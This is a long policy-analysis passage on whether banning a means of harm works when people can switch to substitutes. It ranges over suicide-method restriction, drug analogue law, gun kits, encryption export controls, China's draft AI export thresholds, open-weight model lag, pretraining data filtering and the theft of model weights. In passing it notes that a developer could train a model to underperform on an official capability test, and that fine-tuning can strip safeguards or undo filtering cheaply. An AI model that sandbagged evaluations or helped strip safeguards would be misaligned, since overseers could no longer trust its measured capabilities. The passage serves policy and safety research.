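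Unemployment may explain the rise in suicides by other means. Kreitman and Platt (1984), in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, found a correlation of 0.88 between the two from 1955 to 1980. This is weak evidence of a cause, because any two things that rise over the same period will be correlated. In Scotland and the Netherlands, removing carbon monoxide from domestic gas seemed to have less effect on total suicides. Clarke and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, attribute this to an unrelated rise in other methods. They may be right, but national totals can't show whether such a rise was a coincidence or the result of people switching methods.

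### Pesticides in Sri Lanka

In the mid-1990s, Sri Lanka had one of the highest suicide rates in the world, and pesticides accounted for about four-fifths of the deaths. The government had already banned many of the most toxic products, and between 2008 and 2011 it phased out three more. Knipe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, used police records to follow the results. From 2011 to 2015, the rate of pesticide suicides halved, from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000 people. The rate for other methods barely changed, from 9.9 to 10.1.

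They also compared deaths in 2015 with a projection of the trend before the bans. There were 937 fewer pesticide suicides than projected but only 495 fewer suicides overall, so switching may have offset nearly half the fall in pesticide suicides. Both figures are uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 191 to 828 for the overall difference. The estimate also assumes the old trends would have continued without the bans.

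Hospital records help explain why the bans saved lives even though some people switched. *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024) covers 79,780 patients at ten hospitals. After the bans, pesticides caused a smaller share of poisonings, and medicines and household chemicals a larger one. The proportion of pesticide patients who died fell from 10.9% to 3.9%. Some people also switched to other pesticides. According to *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka*, two other insecticides accounted for 7% of pesticide suicides in an earlier hospital study and 56% in a later rural one. But many of the replacements were less deadly, so *k* was low.

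A second round of bans, which took full effect in 2015, came closer to what Katyal feared. The government restricted four much less toxic pesticides for reasons unrelated to acute poisoning. Noghrehchi and colleagues found no fall in poisonings, and the death rate among pesticide patients roughly doubled compared with the trend just before the bans. People may have switched from milder products to deadlier ones. The evidence is weaker than for the first round because fewer hospitals collected data after 2016.

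### Impulse and planning

Knipe and colleagues note that most self-poisoning in Asia is impulsive, and that restricting access works particularly well for impulsive acts. A ban adds delay and effort, and a sudden urge may pass before the person finds another method. Someone who has planned an act for months can use the delay to look for a substitute.

Motorcycle theft follows the same pattern. After 1980, West Germany began to enforce its helmet law more strictly, so a thief who took a motorcycle on impulse stood out if he had no helmet, though one who planned ahead could have brought one. Clarke reports that motorcycle thefts fell from 153,153 in 1980 to 54,208 in 1986. Car thefts were only about 6,000 higher in 1986 than in 1980, and bicycle thefts were lower, though both had risen in between.

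England's experience with steering locks was less encouraging. From 1971, new cars had to have them but old cars did not. *Situational measures and mechanisms*, a textbook chapter, gives figures for London in 1969 and 1973. Thefts of new cars fell from 192 to 47, thefts of old cars rose from 725 to 871, and the total went from 917 to 918. In Germany, where the rule covered old cars as well, car theft fell and stayed down, according to Clarke. The London figures cover only two years, so we cannot tell whether thefts would have risen without the locks. But they are what we would expect if thieves could easily find a car that was almost as good and had no steering lock.

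Complete switching seems to be unusual. Felson and Clarke wrote in *Opportunity Makes the Thief* (1998) that no study had ever found it. A later review of 102 crime prevention studies, which Clarke cites, found no switching in 68 of them and only partial switching in the rest. Even organised criminals don't always switch. When American phone companies stopped the cloning of mobile phones, a fraud that had cost up to $800 million a year, the next most common phone fraud showed no sign of increasing. However, researchers can miss offenders who move to a place or a crime that nobody is measuring. Most of these studies also deal with ordinary crime rather than attacks by people willing to spend months preparing.

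### From heroin to fentanyl to nitazenes

People addicted to opioids need the drug every day, so their demand continues when one source closes. In 2010 the maker of OxyContin, a prescription painkiller, made the pills harder to crush and inject. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) found that heroin deaths began to climb the following month, and climbed most where heroin and painkillers had been easiest to get. The paper estimated that each painkiller death prevented was replaced by a heroin death, which means *s* × *k* was about one.

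Fentanyl then largely replaced heroin in the United States. Synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, were involved in about 3,000 American overdose deaths in 2013 and more than 70,000 in 2022. Fentanyl is roughly 50 times as strong as heroin, so a smuggler can replace 50 kilograms of heroin with one kilogram of fentanyl. Many users never chose to switch, because dealers mixed fentanyl into heroin or sold it under heroin's name. Prohibition gives smugglers a reason to prefer drugs that are easy to hide, but fentanyl is also cheap and needs no poppy fields, so it might have spread even without stricter enforcement against heroin.

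Nitazenes are another family of synthetic opioids, and some are stronger than fentanyl. They began to spread around 2019, the year China placed the whole class of fentanyl variants under control. In Estonia, fentanyl replaced heroin after a shortage in the early 2000s. Police broke up the main fentanyl suppliers in 2017, and drug deaths fell from about 110 that year to about 30 in 2019. By 2023 they were back above 100, and nitazenes were involved in nearly half. The police action probably saved lives for several years, but the benefit shrank once dealers found another supply.

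### Australia's gun law

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Australia then banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, and the government bought back about 650,000 guns. Gun deaths continued to fall, but researchers disagree about how much of the fall was due to the law.

In *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?* (2010), Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill compared Australian states where people handed in more guns with states where they handed in fewer. They estimated that the buyback cut gun suicides by almost 80%, and found no significant increase in suicides by other means. This design accounts for national trends, but Australia has only eight states and territories to compare.

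Jeanine Baker and Samara McPhedran (2007), in *Gun Laws and Sudden Death*, instead projected the pre-1996 trend forward. Gun suicides fell faster than projected but gun homicides did not, and Baker and McPhedran doubted that the law had caused the fall in suicides. This method may hide a real effect, because gun deaths were already falling, and any falling trend eventually leaves little room for further improvement.

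Simon Chapman, Philip Alpers and Michael Jones (2016) found that gun deaths in Australia fell by 3% a year before the 1996 gun law and by 4.9% a year after it. But suicides by other means, which had been rising, also began to fall, so the researchers could not say how much the law had contributed. The fall in those suicides counts against large-scale switching, which would have pushed them up.

The three studies differ over whether people switch to other methods, a question that *Firearms and Suicide*, a chapter in a 2005 review by the US National Research Council, calls difficult to answer. Many studies link the number of guns to the share of suicides that involve a gun, but with fewer guns that share would fall even if everyone switched to another method. A study therefore has to measure total suicides as well.

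### What would replace a frontier model

A person who cannot use a frontier model has several alternatives. An older or open-weight model does the same kind of work less well. Specialised software, such as a program that searches code for flaws, may do one task better but takes more skill to use. A human expert can adapt advice to the problem, but costs money and may call the police or refuse to help. A search engine finds published information, but the user must work out how to apply it.

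An *uplift study* measures how much difference a model makes compared with these alternatives. Researchers assign people at random to two groups and give both the same task, usually a harmless substitute for a dangerous one. One group has the model, and the other has only the next-best tool. Because chance decides who gets the model, a large enough difference between the groups is probably due to the model:

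uplift = success rate with the model − success rate with the next-best tool.

How much a frontier model appears to help people depends on what the comparison group may use instead. In an early study that OpenAI published in 2024, 100 biology students and experts answered questions about making biological threats. The comparison group used only the internet, while the others also had GPT-4. This measures what GPT-4 adds to internet search. To judge a ban that covers only frontier models, a study would also have to give the comparison group the best open-weight model, since people could switch to it.

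Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task with a search engine, 25% with an open-weight model and 30% with a frontier model. A study that compares the frontier model with the search engine finds an uplift of 20 percentage points. But if everyone who is denied the frontier model switches to the open-weight one, banning the frontier model prevents only five successes in every 100 attempts. A ban on the best model prevents the fewest successes when the second best is nearly as good, which is the problem London had with steering locks.

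A small uplift is also harder to measure. By the usual statistical standards, a study needs about 60 people in each group to reliably detect a difference between success rates of 10% and 30%, but about 1,250 in each group if the rates are 25% and 30%. A small study that finds no significant uplift therefore cannot rule out a difference of five percentage points. Volunteers may also give up after a few hours, whereas a determined attacker can spend months trying one tool after another. The evidence from suicide prevention is a poor guide to how such an attacker would behave, though it may apply better to someone who misuses a model on impulse, for example to make a humiliating fake picture of a classmate.

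Switching can also make misuse harder to detect. If a provider's refusals push an attacker from a hosted frontier model to an open-weight model on his own computer, he has a weaker tool but a better chance of going unnoticed. He may still do less harm overall. However, an uplift study that counts only successful tasks would not measure how much harder he is to detect.

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about whether less capable models could find the same software flaws, as Anthropic claimed. An independent uplift study could have tested this, but its result would have applied only to the tools available at the time. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison whenever someone released a better open-weight model.

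## How to define what is banned

If a chemist adds a few atoms to a banned drug, the result may be much the same drug, but a ban that names only the original won't cover it. Legislators have tried four kinds of wording to deal with such analogues, and drug law has used them all. They can list each banned thing by name, describe a structure that the banned things share, ban anything that has a certain effect, or ban a whole category and exempt its harmless members.

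### Naming a drug or its family

The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 relies mainly on lists. It sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I includes heroin and other drugs with no accepted medical use. A list gives clear notice, because a seller can look up a drug's name and a police laboratory can identify it. But officials can list only the drugs they know about. In the early 1980s, chemists in California sold variants of fentanyl that were not on any schedule, and when the DEA listed one, the chemists could switch to another.

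A structural definition covers variants nobody has made yet. The HALT Fentanyl Act, which became law in July 2025, permanently put "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I as a class, after seven years of temporary orders. The class includes any substance that differs from fentanyl in specified ways at one or more of five places in the molecule. Prosecutors don't have to prove that a substance in the class affects people. Critics of the bill pointed to early government tests in which some of these substances seemed inactive and at least one seemed to block opioids, as the overdose antidote naloxone does.

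Suppose a chemical family has 1,000 possible members, of which 200 are dangerous. A list that names 50 of the dangerous ones leaves chemists 150 others to sell. A ban on the whole family covers all 200, but also 800 harmless substances. The burden of banning those 800 depends on how many people have lawful uses for them. Hardly anyone except researchers has a lawful use for an obscure fentanyl variant, and the HALT Act makes it easier for researchers to get permission. The same wording would impose a far greater burden if every member of the family had thousands of lawful users.

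### Similar structure and similar effect

Congress had tried a more flexible definition in the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986. The Act treats a substance intended for human consumption as a Schedule I drug if it passes two tests. Its chemical structure must be "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II. Its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect must also be substantially similar to or greater than that of such a drug, or the seller must claim or intend that it is.

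The Act's grammar can be read to make the tests alternatives, but most courts have required both. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal court in Colorado explained that a test based on effect alone would be too broad, because it could make alcohol and caffeine illegal drugs.

The defendants in *Forbes* had sold alpha-ethyltryptamine (AET), which was briefly marketed as an antidepressant in the 1960s. Prosecutors called it an analogue of two banned hallucinogens, DMT and DET. The expert chemists disagreed about whether the structures were substantially similar and had no agreed method for deciding. The court held that the Act was too vague as applied to AET, because an ordinary person could not have known that selling it was a crime and the police could enforce such a rule arbitrarily. The DEA then put AET on the list by name in 1993. Most courts have upheld the Act against similar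 challenges, so *Forbes* shows only that the definition can fail in a hard case.

The Supreme Court reduced the problem of notice in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Stephen McFadden had sold "bath salts", stimulant powders labelled as unfit for human consumption, to a video shop in Virginia. The Court held that prosecutors must prove one of two kinds of knowledge. Either the defendant knew that the substance was illegal under the federal drug laws, even if he did not know which substance it was, or he knew what the substance was, including the structure and effects that make it an analogue, even if he thought it was legal, as a chemist who misread the law might. A courier who believes he is carrying ordinary bath crystals is therefore innocent.

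### Forbidding everything psychoactive

Britain went further with the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016. It covers any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Parliament exempted alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food, medicines and drugs already controlled under other laws. Making or supplying a covered substance is a crime, but simply possessing one is not, except in places such as prisons.

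A chemist cannot get around this definition by making a small change to a molecule, but it was unclear exactly which substances the definition covered. Churches asked whether it would cover incense. The government first thought it covered "poppers", inhaled chemicals that give a short rush, but changed its mind when its scientific advisers said that poppers affect the brain only indirectly. In 2017, two prosecutions for selling nitrous oxide collapsed in a dispute over whether the gas was an exempt medicine.

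The Home Office reviewed the Act in 2018 and found that more than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling the drugs, and that use had fallen among adults in general. Deaths involving new psychoactive substances in England and Wales fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017. But street dealers took over much of the trade, and use remained common among homeless people and prisoners. The Act may not explain the whole fall in deaths, because in December 2016 the government also banned a large family of synthetic cannabis substitutes by chemical structure, under its older drug law. The end of open sales is easier to attribute to the Act, since the shops had relied on their products being legal.

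### When a kit counts as a gun

A seller can also evade a definition by stopping just before the product meets it. American companies sold kits of gun parts without the serial numbers and background checks that federal law requires for firearms, and left the buyer to drill a few holes and assemble the parts. In 2022 the federal firearms agency issued a rule that treated some of these kits as firearms.

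In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two. The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire a shot, and expressly includes starter guns. The Court considered a kit called "Buy Build Shoot", which someone had turned into a working pistol in 21 minutes with common tools. It reasoned that if a starter gun that takes longer to convert is a weapon, so is this kit. Because the manufacturers had challenged the whole rule, the Court only had to find that it was valid for some kits, and it left open how incomplete a kit must be to fall outside the Act. "Readily" has no exact boundary either, but a court can test how much time, skill and equipment a conversion takes.

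### China's draft thresholds for AI

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed to add 23 AI technologies to a catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by an American law firm, describes the entries. Exporting the weights, source code or architecture of a model would require a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

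- Training it took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

*技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), from the Beijing law firm JT&N, also reads the conditions as alternatives. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* instead describes the size and rank conditions as applying to models trained on "important data", meaning information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. That reading would exclude many large models.

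As a rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. Applying this rule to the invented models below shows how differently the first two conditions work.

| Parameters | Active at a time | Training tokens | Training operations | Size condition met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion | 50 billion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | Parameters |
| 1 trillion | All | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Computation |
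| 900 billion | All | 18 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁵ | Neither |

The third model meets neither condition, although training it took 16 times as much computation as the first. A parameter count is particularly misleading for Chinese models. Kyle Chan explained in written testimony to a US House committee that Chinese developers rely heavily on "mixture-of-experts" designs, which use only some of the parameters for each token.

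The third model might still need a licence because of its rank. A top-ten rule keeps up with progress without revision, but it makes a model's legal status depend on its competitors. A developer could need a licence in March but not in June because three rivals had released better models, even though its own model was just as dangerous. A developer might also stay off the list by not submitting its model for ranking.

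The draft also defines some technologies by their effects. It would ban exports of AI that writes malicious code and adapts it to avoid detection, if the technology meets set thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps find software flaws would need only a licence, and JT&N point out that defenders use it too.

China's commerce ministry argues that precise figures make the limits clear to companies, and promises to remove technologies from its export control catalogue once they are no longer advanced, according to IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). But a model that can help someone make a virus may be just as dangerous after it stops being advanced, so that would be the wrong reason to remove it.

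The consultation closed on 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. But exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October.

Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Tencent and Moonshot have already released models with weaker offensive cyber skills, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. If the skills are really gone, a definition by capability gave developers a reason to remove the dangerous part and keep the rest, which a limit on size could not have done. But a developer could also train a model to do badly on the official test. Xiaojian Li, who runs an AI safety firm, told Ding and Anderson that leaving attack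 material out of training is a good compromise, but that no method yet removes the risk completely.

### Why training computation is a weak proxy

SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed, also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, uses the bill to show what is wrong with such definitions. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that does better the longer it works on a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but had almost certainly used less computation than the bill's threshold. Some of these models' ability comes from computation that users pay for after training, which the threshold does not count.

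It is also unclear which operations count toward the total. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the final training run and 3 × 10²⁵ to generate artificial training text. The model exceeds the threshold only if both count. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the same question about training runs that fail and have to restart, and about models that keep learning after release. A legislature could answer each question, but another legislature might answer differently, and developers could design their training around the answers.

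A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time. If the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as the estimate in the discussion of chips suggests, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need a quarter as many in 16 months. The law would miss new models as capable as the ones it was meant to cover. It would also cover many models far from the frontier if ordinary models come to be trained with more computation.

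Measuring dangerous capabilities directly would avoid these problems, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it would give developers a "perverse" incentive not to look for them. A company that never tests whether its model can attack a power grid has no result to report. Dangerous abilities may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. A law could partly remove the incentive not to look by using a crude proxy to decide who must test and the test result to decide what they may do. A developer above the computation threshold could not then avoid the rules by leaving its model untested. Errors in the proxy would also do less damage, because a harmless model would face a test instead of a ban.

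### Banning AGI by its outcome

Some campaigners want to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They sometimes define what is banned by its outcome, as any system that could cause human extinction. The legal objection is that nobody could enforce such a ban. Prosecutors would have to act before the outcome happened, so they would need to prove that a model *could* cause it. Experts disagree about that at least as much as the chemists disagreed about AET. A developer could sincerely deny that the ban covered its model, and its lawyers would use the experts' disagreement in its defense.

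One reply is that campaigners can use a vague term if the law itself is precise. The 1994 American ban on "assault weapons" had a vague popular name, but its text listed particular models and features and limited new magazines to ten rounds. The objectors accept this, but say that campaigners still need an answer when a legislator asks which systems they mean. Some campaigners answer that development should stop at the present level of capability.

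The 1994 law also shows how a precise definition can fail. The features it listed included bayonet mounts and flash suppressors. Manufacturers removed them and kept selling rifles that fired the same way, while powerful hunting rifles remained legal. Supporters of an outcome-based ban take this as a warning against long technical lists. They would rather persuade the leaders of the major powers that dangerous AI systems are intolerable, and have them enforce the ban as they enforce limits on nuclear weapons, with sanctions and, as a last resort, military force. Governments would then treat any new route to the same danger as forbidden, even if nobody had listed it. The objectors doubt that governments would stand up to large technology companies, which have already weakened voluntary codes.

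The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that a ban can combine a broad definition with specific lists. It defines a chemical weapon to include any toxic chemical intended for a forbidden purpose, so a new nerve agent intended as a weapon is illegal from the start. Inspectors use separate lists of chemicals to decide what to check, and member states can update those lists. They added the Novichok agents in 2019, the year after an attack with one in Salisbury, England, but the convention already banned using them as weapons. An AI treaty could likewise state its purpose broadly and let a technical body set the thresholds. But toxicity is much easier to measure than the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, so an AI treaty would have to rely more on its thresholds than the convention does on its lists.

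### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would define which developers to regulate, rather than which models or uses are dangerous. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI developers to banks, whose products change quickly and can suddenly become riskier if the bank is badly run. Medicines, by contrast, stay much the same after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them one at a time.

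Spending is easier to check than capability, and companies change more slowly than their models. A rule that applies to companies can also cover dangers that no single model creates, such as careless protection of a secret training method, and it spares small firms. But, like California's revenue exemption, it would miss a small firm with a dangerous model. A large firm might also try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, unless the law counted related companies together.

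The bigger limitation for a ban is that this definition specifies who must follow the rules, not what other people may possess. Someone who steals a model's weights has spent nothing on research, so the definition would not cover them. A possession offence would still need a definition of the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not claim that their approach should replace every other kind of rule.

### The AI version of an analogue

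Distillation, training one model on another's answers, is the closest AI equivalent to moving an atom. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its much larger R1 model. DeepSeek reported that one with seven billion parameters solved 55.5% of the problems from a difficult mathematics competition, while OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 9.3%. Training a model of that size, even on 20 trillion tokens, would take less than a hundredth of the computation in China's threshold. The small model was not as good as R1, and mathematics is not a dangerous capability, but the example shows that a skill can be transferred to a model too small for a size limit to catch.

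A legislature could extend a ban to any model trained on a banned model's answers. But AI-written text is now so common online that, without a cut-off, the ban might cover almost every new model. China's draft has a similar problem with "important data". According to JT&N, it may exclude a model if such data make up no more than 0.1% of its training data and the developer meets other conditions. For a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, that allows up to 20 billion tokens of such data. The draft also does not control hosted access, so a foreign customer could question a restricted model through its public service and train a copy on the answers without anyone exporting the weights.

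Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, produces far more variants than any drug chemist could. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. A list of forbidden files would be useless against them, because changing a single parameter produces a different file. Software could easily measure how similar two sets of weights are, which the chemists in *Forbes* could not do for molecules. But small changes to the weights can add a dangerous skill or remove a safeguard, so two nearly identical models may behave very differently. A ban on the whole family, like the HALT Act's for fentanyl, would take away thousands of translation and customer-service tools along with the few dangerous versions.

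Added tools can make a model more dangerous without changing the model itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe systems that run dozens or hundreds of small models in parallel, none of which would reach a threshold alone. They also imagine a developer with two models, a capable agent with no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such information. Each model might pass a test on its own that the two would fail if used together.

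The gun-kit ruling suggests that a regulator could ask how much time, money and skill an ordinary user would need to give a model the forbidden capability. The regulator could also test the model with the best available tools attached. However, the time needed to finish a gun kit changes little from year to year, while a new tool could make a harmless model dangerous months after its release. Everyone who had downloaded that model would then possess something forbidden without having done anything new. A rule like the one in *McFadden* would protect people who had never heard of the tool, but it would also make it difficult to convict anyone who could plausibly claim they hadn't.

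## Model weights as a thing that can be copied

Even if a legislature could define exactly which model weights were illegal, the police would still have to get hold of them. Several things help police seize plutonium or a pistol. A seller who hands over the object no longer has it. Because it takes up space, someone has to store it and carry it past people who may notice. Transfers also leave a trail, because the supplier may have kept a record or may talk.

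Published weights have none of these properties. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte. They fit on a drive the size of a matchbox, and a gigabit internet connection can download them in a little over two hours. Anyone who passes them on keeps a copy, and the file doesn't show whether anyone has run it. A stock check like the nuclear inspectors' would not reveal a theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

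Partial success also helps much less when the stolen item is a file. If the police recover 99% of a stolen batch of plutonium, the thieves probably have too little left for a bomb, but anyone who still has one copy of a file can replace all the copies the police delete. If the police have a 99% chance of finding each copy, independently of the rest, their chance of finding all *n* copies is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for 100 copies and about one in 23,000 for 1,000.

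### Encryption software in the 1990s

Until the end of 1996, the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a licence. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Officials investigated him for three years but did not charge him. His supporters later printed the program's source code in books, which they could export legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer. Foreign programmers also wrote their own software, and a 1999 survey led by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

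The rules worked better on companies with mass-market products. Netscape gave Americans a web browser with 128-bit keys, but the version it exported was in effect limited to 40 bits. There are only about a trillion 40-bit keys, and in 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez found the key to one message in eight days, using idle time on about 120 computers. Many foreign users kept the weak encryption anyway, because it came with the browser.

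The government lifted most of these limits in January 2000. By then the controls had delayed strong encryption in ordinary products for years but had done little to stop a determined person from getting it. In 2015 researchers showed that many websites still accepted the weak keys that the controls had required for exports, and that attackers could exploit this.

### Files for printing guns

In May 2013 the American group Defense Distributed posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of 3D-printed parts. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days before the State Department demanded their removal, under the same export rules that had once covered PGP. By then other sites had copies, which remained available while the group and the government spent years in court over whether the group could post the files again.

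In 2015, the Australian state of New South Wales made unauthorised possession of digital files for printing guns a crime, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. It is hard to tell whether this has reduced the number of printed guns. The law lets police charge a suspect if they find the files on the suspect's computer, but they first need a reason to search it.

Someone with a gun file still needs a printer, some skill, ammunition and usually metal parts. In 2019 a man attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, with homemade weapons, some of which had printed parts. He killed two people nearby, but his guns jammed repeatedly. Later designs work better, but a government that has lost control of the file can still regulate ammunition, whereas someone with a model's weights needs only a few chips, which he can rent.

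### Images of child sexual abuse

Bans on possessing images of child sexual abuse remain in force even though the images are as easy to copy as any other file. Britain has had such a ban since 1988, and the US Supreme Court upheld Ohio's in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990). Someone abused a child to make each image, and each further viewing harms the victim again. Under the earlier test, the ban is worthwhile even if it removes only a small share of the copies, because it sacrifices almost no lawful value.

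Online companies do much of the enforcement. Software converts each known image into a short code, called a *hash*, and companies compare uploads with a list of these codes. The hash stays nearly the same if someone resizes the picture. American companies must report the material once they know about it. The national clearinghouse received about 20.5 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in 2024.

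According to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, Britain hosted 18% of known child sexual abuse material in 1996 and has hosted less than 1% since 2003. But in 2024 the foundation confirmed such material on more than 290,000 web pages worldwide, a record. The ban and the companies' efforts seem to have driven the material out of British data centres without ending the trade.

A possession offence for model weights would lack most of these advantages. Storing a model harms nobody by itself, and the model may have thousands of lawful uses. A host could recognise a known model much as it recognises a known image, unless the owner had encrypted the file.

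### How far published models trail the frontier

The value of keeping a frontier model closed depends partly on what people can already download. Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used to measure models' hacking ability in July 2026. One was a set of 70 short tasks, and the other was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours.

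National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports estimates by CAISI, AISI's American counterpart. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* added a result from a separate hacking index. The Chinese company Z.ai makes GLM, the leading open-weight family in several of these comparisons.

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
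| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months on hacking for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by July. The open models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

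Open models can be only months behind closed ones and still be much less capable, because progress is uneven. In April 2026 AISI saw two closed models make some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded, and it cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. The Decoder reports that a later joint test by AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so even the best scores may overstate what a model could do to a well-protected company.

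The lag indicates roughly how long a restriction on hosted models can stay effective. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and an open-weight model gains it in June, restricting the closed model protects people for about five months. AISI wants defenders to use this time to strengthen their systems.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Someone who runs a published model himself has no provider to monitor him, and he can often train away its refusals. Some researchers have therefore tried to keep models from learning dangerous material at all.

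O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters and removed text about dual-use biology from the training data of some. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the total. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a harmless proxy for knowledge about biological weapons, and the researchers saw no loss on unrelated subjects. The filtered models also withstood further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filters had removed, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after the main training could withstand. But they could still use dangerous information that someone supplied, for instance through a search tool.

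In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents from training data, using medicine as a harmless test topic. On medical text, their largest filtered model performed as if it had been trained with only one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering became more effective as models grew.

The newest results are less encouraging. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) left virus proteins out of the training data for models that learn from protein sequences and can predict the effects of mutations. From the smallest model to the largest, filtered versions improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in virus proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Retroviruses accounted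 for most of the loss, and predictions for some other virus families hardly got worse.

Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance and cost only about $80 in computing time, even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with a suitable dataset and the skill to use it could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100.

These findings are compatible. Three hundred million tokens is a lot of extra training compared with earlier attacks on safeguards, but it is less than a thousandth of the 550 billion tokens O'Brien and colleagues used to train each model. The main obstacles are therefore finding the data and knowing what to do with it. Filtering protects best when few people hold the missing data, since it protects poorly against anyone who can download it. Filtering is probably less suitable for preventing hacking, because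 a model needs much of the same knowledge to repair software as to attack it.

### Preventing release and theft

While only the developer has the weights, a government can still stop it from publishing them, so the main danger is theft. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not recover them all.

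RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identified 38 ways to attack a developer's security and described five levels of protection. RAND judged that the highest level, meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states, was not yet achievable. The size of the file helps the developer, because limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights makes copying them slow. At one megabit a second, copying a terabyte takes about three months, compared with about two hours at one gigabit a second. Anthropic announced controls on outgoing data in 2025, but these would not stop an employee who could copy the weights onto a drive and walk out with it.

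A US export rule of January 2025 required licences for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, but exempted weights that anyone could already download. Chris McGuire, a former official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, says the Trump administration is not enforcing the model controls it inherited. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that the administration's own voluntary review of new models apparently leaves out open-weight ones. Those models seem to need review more, because if officials find a problem after release, a developer can withdraw a hosted model but not published weights.

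### Controls that remain after release

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. The most likely are companies that run models for other people, large data centres, and websites that distribute the files.

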